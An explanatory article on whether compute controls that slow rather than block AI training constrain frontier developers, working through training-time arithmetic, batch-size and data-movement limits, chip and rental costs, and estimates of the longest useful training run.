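# Does doubling the length of AI training runs constrain frontier developers? Compute controls that slow training instead of blocking it

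## What does it mean to slow a training run instead of blocking it?

Compute controls are rules that limit the speed, number, linking or use of the specialised chips on which companies train AI systems. The best known are the US export controls of October 2022, which restrict sales of such chips to China. Some controls aim to prevent a developer from training a given model at all, while others let the developer train it on worse or fewer chips, which takes longer or costs more. "Going from one day to two" is shorthand for a restriction that doubles the time a developer needs. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether such a restriction constrains anyone.

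A training run is the computation that produces a model. It works through a mass of data, repeatedly adjusting the very large set of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. This can take from hours to months, depending on the size of the run. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), training is the most compute-intensive part of building an AI system, and at the largest scale it often takes thousands of chips in one data centre. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Our World in Data defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2023 and 2024, at around 10²⁵ FLOP.

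### How long a run takes

The wall-clock time of a run (the calendar time, as distinct from the hours its chips work between them) follows from its size and from the speed of the hardware:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{total FLOP}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{utilization}}$$

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues rearrange the same relation to estimate how much compute was used to train a published model. They multiply training time by the number of processors, the peak speed of each processor and the utilization.

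Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Real runs fall well short of it because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is typically 30–50% for large runs spread over many chips, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Chips exchange data during training over links called the interconnect, and slow links lower utilization. The whole denominator is the developer's throughput, the useful operations per second that all the chips deliver together.

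In one example, Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train ImageGPT, a 2020 image-generation model. Its developer reported that training one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the run used 2,500 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 86,400, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A V100-day is one V100 chip working for one day, so the reported figure gives the product of chips and days but not how long the run took. With 2,500 chips, the run would take one day. If every chip were half as fast, the same total FLOP would take two days. The developer could accept the longer run, or buy another 2,500 of the slow chips and still finish in one day, with twice as many chips to pay for and power. The slowdown factor (how many times longer the same run takes on the same number of chips)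 is two in both cases.

This example slightly overstates the benefit of buying more chips, because it holds utilization at 30% even though 5,000 chips have more data to exchange than 2,500. It also uses a one-day run, and policymakers don't worry about runs that short. In the 2023 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, a compute policy researcher, described the runs at issue as needing more than 1,000 chips for "a couple of months". Doubling the length of such a run would add another couple of months.

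### Which controls slow a run and which forbid it

Each kind of compute control affects a particular term of the identity. The last column below applies each one to the ImageGPT run on 2,500 chips.

| Control | Term it touches | Effect on the one-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on chip speed | Peak speed per chip | At half speed: two days, or one day on 5,000 chips |
| Cap on chip numbers | Number of chips | With 1,250 chips: two days, and buying more is no way out |
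| Limit on interconnect | Utilization | If utilization drops from 30% to 15%: two days, and extra chips help less because they share the slow links |
| Throttle built into the chip | Peak speed or utilization, while the throttle is on | One day normally, two days at half performance |
| Legal limit on total FLOP | Total FLOP | One day if the limit lies above 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, illegal if it lies below |

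Every control here except the legal limit on total FLOP restricts the rate of computation, so a training run will still finish eventually as long as that rate is above zero. How much a control slows the run depends on what the developer can substitute. A cap on chip speed is the weakest of these controls because the developer can compensate by using more chips.

US rules have affected several terms at once. The controls of October 2022 set thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, as Gregory Allen of CSIS explained in written testimony to the US House science committee. Nvidia designed a degraded chip, the H800, to comply with them. A rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 sets a threshold for the number of chips multiplied by their speed, so swapping fast chips for a larger number of slow ones doesn't get round it. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’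 2.0* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, that will give companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip speed). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports second-hand that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

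The identity shows how long training would take under such a ceiling. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in training, so 750 of them at 40% utilization deliver about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A developer limited to that throughput would need about 13 months for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶. The rule bans neither run, but a delay of ten years is close to a ban on the larger one.

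Limits on interconnect are harder to classify, because a mild limit only slows the run by lowering utilization, while a severe one is meant to stop developers from assembling large clusters. For this purpose, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses "fixed set" designs, which cap the bandwidth between chips or the number of chips that can communicate during a run. Sastry and colleagues likewise list physical limits on networking among the means of enforcing prohibitions, and put "changing the overall pace of AI progress" under a different heading, the allocation of compute. But a fixed set caps only the size of the cluster, and a small cluster can reach the same total compute by running for longer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that evasion by spreading training over time or across disconnected clusters may be hard to detect unless someone audits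 how the chips are used. Newer training methods also need less bandwidth than older ones for comparable results. The paper therefore recommends such limits only together with mechanisms that track or limit total compute directly.

Throttles, which cut a chip's performance while it is running, are still a research idea. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) contrasts them with caps that a manufacturer sets once, and tests them in simulations of trained models answering queries, not of training. Congress is considering requiring chipmakers to track where their chips are, which would not affect the chips' speed. The Chip Security Act would impose this requirement, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to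 attach to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Unlike a control that slows training, a legal limit on total FLOP can't be met by training for longer, because it counts operations regardless of how long they take. The US nearly had such a limit in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis describes restrictions on companies from outside the top tier that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice the compute of Meta's Llama 405B. In CSIS's reading, the aim was to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, while the bottom tier, including China, was to get no advanced chips at all. The rule was therefore meant to slow some countries and block others. No administration enforced it, and the rule of November 2026 formally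 rescinded it.

Some proposals go much further than the Diffusion Rule did. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls for legal limits on compute, enforced in hardware, and notes that chipmakers already lock and unlock features remotely, even in data-centre processors. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development everywhere on demand. A control that only delays a forbidden run would not meet that aim.

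### One late run, a lasting loss of speed, and slower growth

"Twice as slow" can describe three situations, and the arguments for and against compute controls tend to slide from one to another.

The mildest slowdown delays a single training run. If something halves a developer's throughput for that whole run, the run takes twice as long, so a one-day run finishes a day late and a 90-day run finishes 90 days late. The developer then returns to full speed.

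If the chips stay slow, the final run is only part of the bill. Training compute, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines it, covers the operations needed to train the final version of a system, and so it omits whatever the developer tried first. That can be a lot. Allen made the point about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model was said to have cost only about $5 million: the figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments, as well as the fine-tuning after the main run and the compute for serving users. All of this work needs chips, and slow chips delay all of it. Suppose two developers have the same work to do and constant throughput, one at full speed and one at half. After a year the slower one is six months behind, and after two years it is a year behind. (This probably overstates the loss, since researchers also spend time on things that no chip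 can speed up.)

Slower growth of compute is a different problem, because in practice no frontier developer's throughput stands still. Epoch AI attributes the growth of training compute to larger clusters, faster chips and longer runs. Utilization may be a fourth factor, though only 22 models in the data had estimates for it, with a slight upward trend. These are the terms of the time identity, each rising from year to year, and a control can hold back any of them without slowing any run on the day it takes effect. Slower growth widens the ratio between two developers' compute every year, whereas a lasting loss of throughput keeps that ratio fixed. If two developers start level and one doubles its compute every year while the other, under some restriction, increases its compute by only half, the first has a third more compute after one year and more than four times as much after five.

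### The dispute

One view is that the delay is trivial and that money can remove it. Rakesh Kumar, a professor of computer engineering, argues in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025) that "Advanced AI chips simply reduce the cost of AI." A faster chip only means that a developer needs fewer of them, he says, and China can make up the difference with clever software, cheaper engineering, good packaging and a fast-growing power supply. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued the same on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026. He said that training is parallel work, so a country with spare energy and empty data centres can use four or ten times as many chips. When his host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that Huawei's 910C chip has between a third and a half of the performance of Nvidia's H200, Huang replied, "They use twice as many." The one-day run on 5,000 chips is an example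 of this approach. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips to China, but his arithmetic is sound as long as the extra chips exist and work well together.

The opposing view is that frontier models take months to train and developers train more than one. Doubling a three-month run adds three months, and the experiments before the run and everything the developer does with the model afterwards also take twice as long. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Jordan Schneider and Heim argue that newer models, which may "think" for minutes before they answer, also raise the demand for compute after training. On this view, better software doesn't remove the disadvantage, because the side with more chips can use it too. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) makes that argument about DeepSeek's efficiency gains, which American companies can apply to far larger stocks of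 chips. Patel added that it also matters who gets there first. Anthropic had just withheld a model, Mythos Preview, because of its skill at finding security holes, and was giving American companies time to patch their software first. He argued that they would not have had that time if a Chinese developer had got there sooner.

Neither side disputes the identity, but they disagree about one of its terms, the number of chips a restricted developer can get. Patel cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth of the computing power available to the US, because export controls on chipmaking equipment limit its factories to an older manufacturing process. Huang answered that Huawei had just had a record year and shipped "millions" of chips. They also disagree about whether there is a key threshold for compute. Huang said China had already passed the amount needed to train a dangerous model.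 Patel denied that any key threshold exists and said "any marginal compute is helpful", because a developer with more of it can train a better model and run more copies.

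## How can a developer trade time against chips and money?

Huang's advice to "use twice as many" slow chips relies on the rule that doubling the number of chips halves the training time. This is roughly right over a wide range of cluster sizes. But as the cluster grows, doubling the chips cuts the time by a smaller fraction, and past some size extra chips no longer shorten the run.

### Twice the chips, half the time

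The best documented run near the frontier is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), puts the run at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) using up to 16,384 H100s. Each chip delivered about 400 trillion FLOP/s, or 41% of its peak by Meta's count. The time identity then gives the length of the run:

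$$\frac{3.8\times10^{25}}{16{,}384 \times 400\times10^{12}} \approx 5.8\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 67\ \text{days}$$

The run probably took longer than 67 days. Meta says its chips spent a little over 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, which stretches 67 days to as many as 75. It also lists a configuration with only 8,192 chips, which would train more slowly. The often-quoted figure of 54 days covers only the period in which Meta counted interruptions (466, mostly from faulty hardware).

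The Llama run dates from 2024, and much larger ones have followed, but frontier laboratories no longer publish such details. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a simulator of machine-learning hardware, still uses the Llama run as its reference for training on thousands of chips.

Suppose now that a restriction halves the speed of every chip.

| Case | Chips | Days | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Meta ran it | 16,384 | 67 | 26 |
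| Half speed, same number of chips | 16,384 | 134 | 53 |
| Half speed, twice the chips, no losses | 32,768 | 67 | 53 |
| Half speed, twice the chips, with Meta's measured loss | 32,768 | 72 | 57 |

The last row uses a loss in throughput per chip that Meta observed. Each chip delivered 430 trillion FLOP/s in a cluster of 8,192 chips and 400 trillion in a cluster of 16,384, so doubling the cluster multiplied its total throughput by about 1.86. If the next doubling had the same effect, the developer with slow chips would finish five days late, and would need about 35,500 chips to finish on time.

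That may be too pessimistic for a control that slows only the arithmetic. Chips that compute at half speed need data half as often, so they wait less on links of the same speed. A control that also slows the links removes this advantage.

### Larger batches and their limit

Meta attributes its loss of efficiency to how it divided the work. Training adjusts the weights in steps, each based on a batch of data. The steps have to run one after another because each starts from the weights the previous one produced. When Meta doubled its chips, it kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each group of chips had half as much work per step and ran less efficiently.

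The most obvious way to shorten a run is to use a larger batch, so that each step covers more data and the run needs fewer steps. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of how to adjust the model, and averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch doubles the computation per step but barely changes the adjustment, so the run still needs almost as many steps.

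McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe the trade-off with one equation:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

Here S is the number of steps a run takes to reach a chosen level of performance, and E is the number of training examples it processes on the way. S_min is the smallest number of steps that could reach that level, which would take an unlimited batch. E_min is the smallest number of examples that could reach it, which would take very small batches. The critical batch size is the ratio of the two minimums, B_crit = E_min / S_min. Because E equals the batch size B multiplied by S, the equation can be split into two simpler ones:

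$$\frac{S}{S_{\min}} = 1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}, \qquad \frac{E}{E_{\min}} = 1+\frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}$$

If the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, each step takes the same time as before. Wall-clock time is then proportional to the number of steps, and compute is proportional to the number of examples.

| Batch, as a multiple of B_crit | Steps (time), as a multiple of S_min | Examples (compute), as a multiple of E_min |
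|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

A developer who trains at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Doubling the chips and the batch size cuts the steps to 1.5 times the minimum and raises the examples to 3 times the minimum, so the developer saves 25% of the time but pays for 50% more compute. If the developer starts at a tenth of the critical size, the same doubling saves 45% of the time for 9% more compute.

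If chips run at half speed, every step takes twice as long, so the developer has to halve the number of steps to finish on time. If the original batch was a fraction x of the critical size, this requires 2/(1 − x) times as many chips, which is 2.2 times for x = 0.1 and four times for x = 0.5. At x = 1 no batch is large enough, because the run already takes only twice the minimum number of steps. Developers who already use the most parallelism are therefore the least able to compensate for slower chips by enlarging the batch.

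McCandlish and his co-authors admit that their derivation contains unfounded assumptions, and they support it with experiments on eight tasks, from image recognition to video games. Their measure of noise predicted the largest useful batch only to within an order of magnitude. They also found that the critical size rises during training as the model improves. Meta's practice fits this: it started with batches of 4 million tokens, moved to 8 million early on, and went to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. (Meta gives stability and efficiency as its reasons.)

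How close do large language models come to the limit? Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained around 400 of them to find out how the critical batch size changes with scale. For each batch size they trained models on different amounts of data, worked out how much data each batch size needed to reach the same performance, and fitted the equation above to the results. They found that the critical size depends on the amount of training data D, and hardly at all on the size of the model:

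$$B_{\text{crit}} \approx 0.0471 \times D^{0.462}$$

D is measured in tokens, and the critical batch size in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Ten times as much data makes the critical batch about 2.9 times as large. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues used a different training method and found almost the same exponent, 0.47. The formula of Bergsma and colleagues also fits an older attempt to speed up the training of BERT, a language model from 2018. It puts the critical size for that run at about 12 million tokens per batch, and the researchers gained nothing by going from about 8 million to 17 million.

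For Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch of about 120 million tokens, over seven times what Meta used. If that is right, Meta was at x = 0.13, and with half-speed chips it would have needed 2.3 times as many chips to finish in the same time. With full-speed H100s, it could have raised its batch to the critical size and finished in about 16 days, using 123,000 chips and nearly 80% more compute. But these estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 3.3 billion weights and none trained on more than 549 billion tokens.

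A developer in a hurry can also train a smaller model on more data than usual, which raises the critical batch size and so lets the developer use more chips. In one comparison from *Power Lines*, where both models used large batches, a model with 266 million weights trained on 80 tokens per weight needed less time and less compute than one with 610 million weights trained on 20 tokens per weight. Both models were tiny, though, and this approach is of little use to a developer who is short of data.

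### The limits of moving data

Developers can also keep the batch fixed and divide each step into smaller pieces. Different chips can handle different layers of the model, or different parts of the same layer. The chips then have to combine their results, so dividing a step further means moving more data between them. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) use a theoretical model to calculate how far developers can divide a step, because testing this would take millions of chips.

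They find two limits for a three-month run. Above about 10²⁸ FLOP, chips spend so much time waiting for data that utilization starts to drop. In a typical case, it then falls with the cube root or the fourth root of the number of chips, so halving the time takes 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips. Above about 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips can finish the run in three months. Epoch AI's summary of the same work, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, gives the limits as 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

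The second limit comes from latency, the minimum delay before a message or a calculation completes, however little data it involves. Epoch AI assumes that a model with N weights trains on 20N tokens, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of compute. With a batch of B tokens, this takes 20N/B steps. In each step the data passes forwards and backwards through every layer, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way, and each multiplication takes at least the latency. The run can finish within a time t_train only if

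$$4 \times n_{\text{layer}} \times t_{\text{latency}} \;\le\; \frac{t_{\text{train}} \times B}{20N}$$

With 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the left-hand side is about 4 milliseconds. With a batch of 4 million tokens and a three-month run, the model can then have at most about 400 trillion weights, which corresponds to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Llama was far from this limit, since each of its steps at full batch size took about six seconds, over a thousand times the minimum.

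Both limits grow with the square of the time available if batch size and depth stay the same. A developer who accepts six months instead of three can train a model with four times the compute before utilization starts to fall. Under the first limit, a run of Llama's size would begin to lose efficiency if Meta tried to finish it in less than about four days. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their thresholds could be off by one or two orders of magnitude, which makes the four days uncertain by a factor of three to ten. Even with no loss of efficiency, finishing the same run in one day would take 1.1 million H100s. A frontier developer can't recover much time by compressing a run from months to days.

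The type of control matters a great deal, because a developer with slow chips and fast links can keep adding chips for longer than one with fast chips and slow links. The paper's formulas for bandwidth imply that halving the speed of the links lowers the first threshold sixteenfold, to around 10²⁷ FLOP. Halving the chips' arithmetic speed while leaving links and memory alone *raises* it sixteenfold, because each chip then works longer on every piece of data it receives. The same effect explains why the H100 reaches its limit at a smaller run than the older A100 in Epoch AI's summary. Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than its bandwidth.

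Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated these thresholds by assuming that batch sizes grow slowly, with the sixth root of training compute. A few days before they published, Zhang and colleagues reported the faster growth described above. When Epoch AI put that growth into the model, the point at which utilization starts to fall rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The measurements in *Power Lines* support the higher figure, though the same reservation about small models applies. If the lower threshold is correct, the largest runs would reach it in about 2027 on the 2024 trend.

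Either way, the run in the Llama example is well within the range where more chips save time. At that size, the developer's main problem is getting and paying for the chips.

### Waiting or buying

Waiting costs money because it keeps the cluster busy for longer. In the table of half-speed cases, waiting takes 16,384 chips for 134 days and doubling the cluster takes 32,768 chips for 67 days, so either uses 53 million chip-hours. A developer who rents chips by the hour pays the same for both, apart from the losses of the larger cluster.

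This comparison uses assumed round prices, not market quotations: $2 to rent a chip for an hour, $40,000 to buy and install one, and 8 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. It also assumes that a half-speed chip costs as much as a full-speed one and draws as much power.

At these prices, Llama's 26 million chip-hours cost $53 million. Half-speed chips raise the bill to $106 million if the developer waits and $113 million if it rents twice as many. Renting more chips saves 62 days and costs about $8 million more, or roughly $130,000 per day saved. Nearly all of the harm from the restriction is the extra $53 million that the developer pays either way.

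That $53 million depends on the price of slow chips. If a half-speed chip rents for half as much, the chip bill returns to $53 million for a developer who waits and rises only slightly for one who doubles the number of chips. Kumar's claim that better chips only reduce costs is closest to right in this case, but the restriction still adds costs because the developer needs twice as much space and power.

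Buying another 16,384 chips costs about $655 million. If the developer has no use for them after this run and can't resell them, each day saved costs about $10.6 million. If it keeps them busy for four years, this run uses up only a small part of their value, and each day saved costs about $70,000, which is below the rental figure. The cost of finishing on time therefore varies by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on how much other work the developer has for the chips, such as a long queue of experiments.

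The cost of electricity hardly affects the choice. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so Meta's chips together drew about 11.5 megawatts and used about 18 gigawatt-hours over 67 days, which comes to $1.5 million at the assumed price. Half-speed chips would use about twice as much energy whether the developer waits or doubles the cluster. Power capacity is harder to get than energy, because doubling the cluster requires another 11.5 megawatts at the same site, plus power for the rest of the servers and the cooling. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that when all the chips paused or restarted together, demand swung by tens of megawatts, which strained the power grid.

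The developer has to weigh these costs against the value of having the model sooner. Suppose it expects a new model to bring in $1 billion a year and loses that income for every day of delay. Each day then costs $2.7 million, and 62 days cost $170 million. At that value, renting more chips is clearly worthwhile, but buying them is worthwhile only if the developer can recover about three quarters of the purchase price through later use or resale. This estimate probably overstates the value of time, since revenue isn't profit and some customers will buy later. It could also be far too low, because customers may not come back if a rival releases first, and lost revenue doesn't reflect how much a delay matters to a government that wants a model for military use.

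Waiting is cheaper when a developer would have to buy chips for a single run and isn't in a hurry. It also becomes the better choice near the limits of parallel training, where extra chips save less time. If the half-speed Llama run were already at its critical batch size, doubling the chips would save only 34 of the 134 days and add $53 million to the rental bill. Each day saved would cost about $1.6 million, twelve times as much as in the earlier example.

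Delivery times can limit how much a developer speeds up a run by buying chips, even if it can afford them. According to Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, buying tens of thousands of chips involves lengthy negotiation and delivery, and further growth requires new data centres and more factory capacity. A developer could start the half-speed run on its existing 16,384 chips and add another 16,384 when they arrive. The run would finish in 86 days if the new chips arrived after 30 days, and in 114 days if they arrived after 90. Chips that took more than 134 days to arrive would come after the run had finished, so they could only speed up the next one.

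### When the number of chips is limited too

All of these calculations assume that the developer can obtain more chips at some price, which a cap on the number of chips would prevent. With a cap of 16,384 chips running at half speed, the Llama run takes 134 days whether the developer has $100 million or $10 billion.

Better engineering can't fully make up for this. To finish in 67 days with half-speed chips, Meta would have had to raise utilization from about 41% to 81%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, cites an estimate that an H100 can reach at most about 80% of its advertised peak, even when it does nothing except multiply matrices. The study's own run, which took about five days on 128 chips, achieved 56%. If a developer with 16,384 slow chips managed the same, the 134 days would shrink to about 97. (A chip with slower arithmetic and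 unchanged memory might come closer to its own peak, so the ceiling is not exact.)

The reported ceiling under the November 2026 rule is the equivalent of 750 H100s. With that much compute and Meta's utilization, the Llama run would take about four years, whatever mix of fast and slow chips the developer used to reach the ceiling.

A limited chip supply can act as a cap even where no law sets one. If Patel is right about how few chips China can make, a developer there can speed up one run only by taking chips from another, which delays that run instead. Otherwise, it has to train a smaller model or let the run take longer.

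## How long can a training run usefully last?

A developer that can't get more chips can train for longer instead. The time identity sets no maximum length for a run, but chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow while the run is under way. A developer that spends two years training one model may therefore finish behind a rival that started a year later with better chips and methods. Beyond a certain length, a developer would get a stronger model by starting later.

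### Why waiting can beat starting

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a December 1999 paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, works out how long a scientific computation can usefully run. It assumes that the computing power a fixed sum can buy doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a calculation that needs less than 26 months on today's best machine finishes earliest if it starts at once. A longer one finishes earliest if researchers wait until they can buy a machine that will complete it in 26 months. If the calculation needs 41 months on today's machine, they can wait a year before starting and still finish three months sooner.

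Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date, and the developer trains it for the last T years before that date. It uses the chips, algorithms and budget available when the run starts. If these together improve at an exponential rate g, starting T years before the deadline means working with inputs that are worse by a factor of exp(−gT). The developer gains T years of computing in exchange. The effective compute that it reaches (FLOP, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) is therefore

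$$C(T) \propto T\,e^{-gT}, \qquad \frac{dC}{dT} \propto (1-gT)\,e^{-gT}$$

The derivative is positive for runs shorter than 1/g, zero at T = 1/g, and negative for longer runs, so a run of length 1/g gives the developer the most effective compute by the deadline.

Chip speed multiplies C(T) by a constant, so it doesn't change the T that maximizes C(T). A developer with half-speed chips has the same longest useful run as one with full-speed chips, but gets half as much compute from it. If compute controls slow the chips of a developer that already trains for 1/g, the developer can't make up for the lost speed by training longer.

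The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a threefold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency enters the formula as ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Because growth factors multiply, their logarithms add. With algorithms improving 3x a year and chips 1.35x, g is 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40. The combined inputs then improve by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 1/g, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Adding the percentages instead (200% and 35%) would wrongly give 5.1 months.

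The maximum is fairly flat, so a developer that overshoots the best length by a few weeks loses almost no compute. A run of half the best length still reaches 82% of the greatest possible compute, and a run of twice the best length reaches 74%.

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that real developers seldom have a fixed deadline. They reply that many developers start runs at different times, and that in any given quarter the largest new model will come from whoever got closest to the best length. Gottbrath and colleagues answer more directly in their 1999 paper, which fixes the size of the calculation and looks for the earliest finish, with no deadline. They arrive at the same 1/g, which for a doubling time of 18 months is 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months.

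### From 3.6 years to a few months

Sevilla and colleagues calculated several scenarios in 2022 and added another in May 2026. Epoch AI updated one of the 2022 scenarios with newer rates in 2025. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recalculated the limit to include rising budgets. The table gives the yearly growth factors behind each estimate.

| Estimate | Chip performance per dollar | Algorithms | Budgets | Longest useful run |
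|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, chips only | 1.32x | – | – | 3.6 years |
| Same, chips and algorithms | 1.32x | 1.72x | – | 1.2 years |
| Same, chips and budgets | 1.32x | – | 2.8x | 9.1 months |
| Same, all three | 1.32x | 1.72x | 2.8x | 6.5 months |
| Same, all three, adding chips during the run | 1.32x | 1.72x | 2.8x | 10.2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 1.35x | 3x | – | 8.6 months (6.1–14.2) |
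| Rahman, 2026 | 1.37x | 3x | 3.5x | 4.5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues took their rate for algorithms from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. They called this the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspected that it was too low. Epoch AI's later figure of 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x, accounts for most of the drop from 1.2 years to 8.6 months. (Some copies of the 2022 article still give a limit of about 2.5 months, which came from an arithmetical error.)

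The gap between 8.6 and 4.5 months comes mostly from how each estimate treats budget growth. A developer whose chip budget is growing quickly can start with a larger cluster if it waits, which is a reason to keep runs short. Rahman counted this effect in full. Epoch AI left it out in 2025 because it believes engineers can add newly bought chips mid-run, so a developer doesn't have to wait to benefit from them.

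The scenario that Sevilla and colleagues added in 2026 lies between these positions. The developer spends new money on new chips as it comes in, but keeps the algorithms it started with. The best length L then solves

$$k\,(k+g_S)\,g_H\,L \;+\; g_S\,g_I\,\left(e^{kL}-1\right) \;=\; k^2$$

where g_H, g_S and g_I are the rates for chips (hardware), algorithms (software) and budgets (investment), and k is the sum of g_H and g_I. If algorithms stood still, rising budgets would drop out and the limit would return to 3.6 years. Once algorithms improve, budgets matter again. Much of the cluster arrives late in the run anyway, so a developer that postpones the start loses little computing and gets better algorithms for all of it.

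More recent rates change the result only slightly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year and training costs grow 3.5x. With algorithmic progress still at 3x, the simple formula gives 4.4 months if the developer can't add chips during the run, and the equation above gives about six months if it can. Six months is probably the better estimate for a frontier developer, since large companies receive new chips throughout the year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 1.5x for chips, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10x a year, which implies a limit of 5.2 months.

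All of these figures depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers still don't know well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2x to 6x a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3x to 60x. At 60x, with chips and budgets growing as in Epoch AI's figures, the longest useful run would be about nine weeks, so Meta's 67-day Llama run would have been too long.

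That extreme figure probably doesn't belong in the formula. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis tracks the least compute anyone has used to match a capability level, fits a trend at each level, and averages the trends with subjective weights. A developer at the frontier gains less by waiting than one that is catching up, because it can't learn from models that are already ahead of its own.

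### How long runs last in practice

Epoch AI's 2025 update also tracks the actual run lengths of 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release. Their training time grew about 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. Another Epoch AI analysis, which breaks the growth of training compute into its parts, estimates 1.5x. At 1.4x a year, run lengths would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, though the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

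Extended backwards from May 2027, the same trend implies that frontier runs passed 4.5 months in the middle of 2025 and will last about seven months at the end of 2026. If the trend has held, developers have exceeded Rahman's limit for over a year, which would suggest that rising budgets don't shorten runs as much as he assumed. But laboratories disclose too little about their recent runs to show whether it has. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed runs of two to nine months in its projections.

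Commercial pressure can end training well before any of these limits. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI could have used more compute on GPT-5, but that this would have taken more time, and the company probably chose not to because of market competition. On that account, OpenAI was more concerned about releasing late than about the progress in chips it might miss.

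When run lengths stop growing, developers will lose one source of growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of that growth since 2018. To keep up the same pace, developers would have to enlarge their clusters faster or spread runs over more of them, and a developer under a cap on chips could do neither.

### Do developers behave as the formula assumes?

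In 2023, a student mentored by Epoch AI researchers compared the formula with a dataset of 95 training runs. The longest, from 2019, had lasted six months, which exceeded only the tightest limit at the time, 5.4 months. But there was little sign that developers were trading longer runs against better chips. The chips they used had come out two and a half years earlier on average, and gave about half the computing per dollar of the best available. In most years, longer runs didn't use worse chips than shorter ones. People connected with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the student that new chips and methods are too hard to predict for anyone to plan runs around them. The student concluded that the limits were plausible but that the formula didn't describe how developers make decisions.

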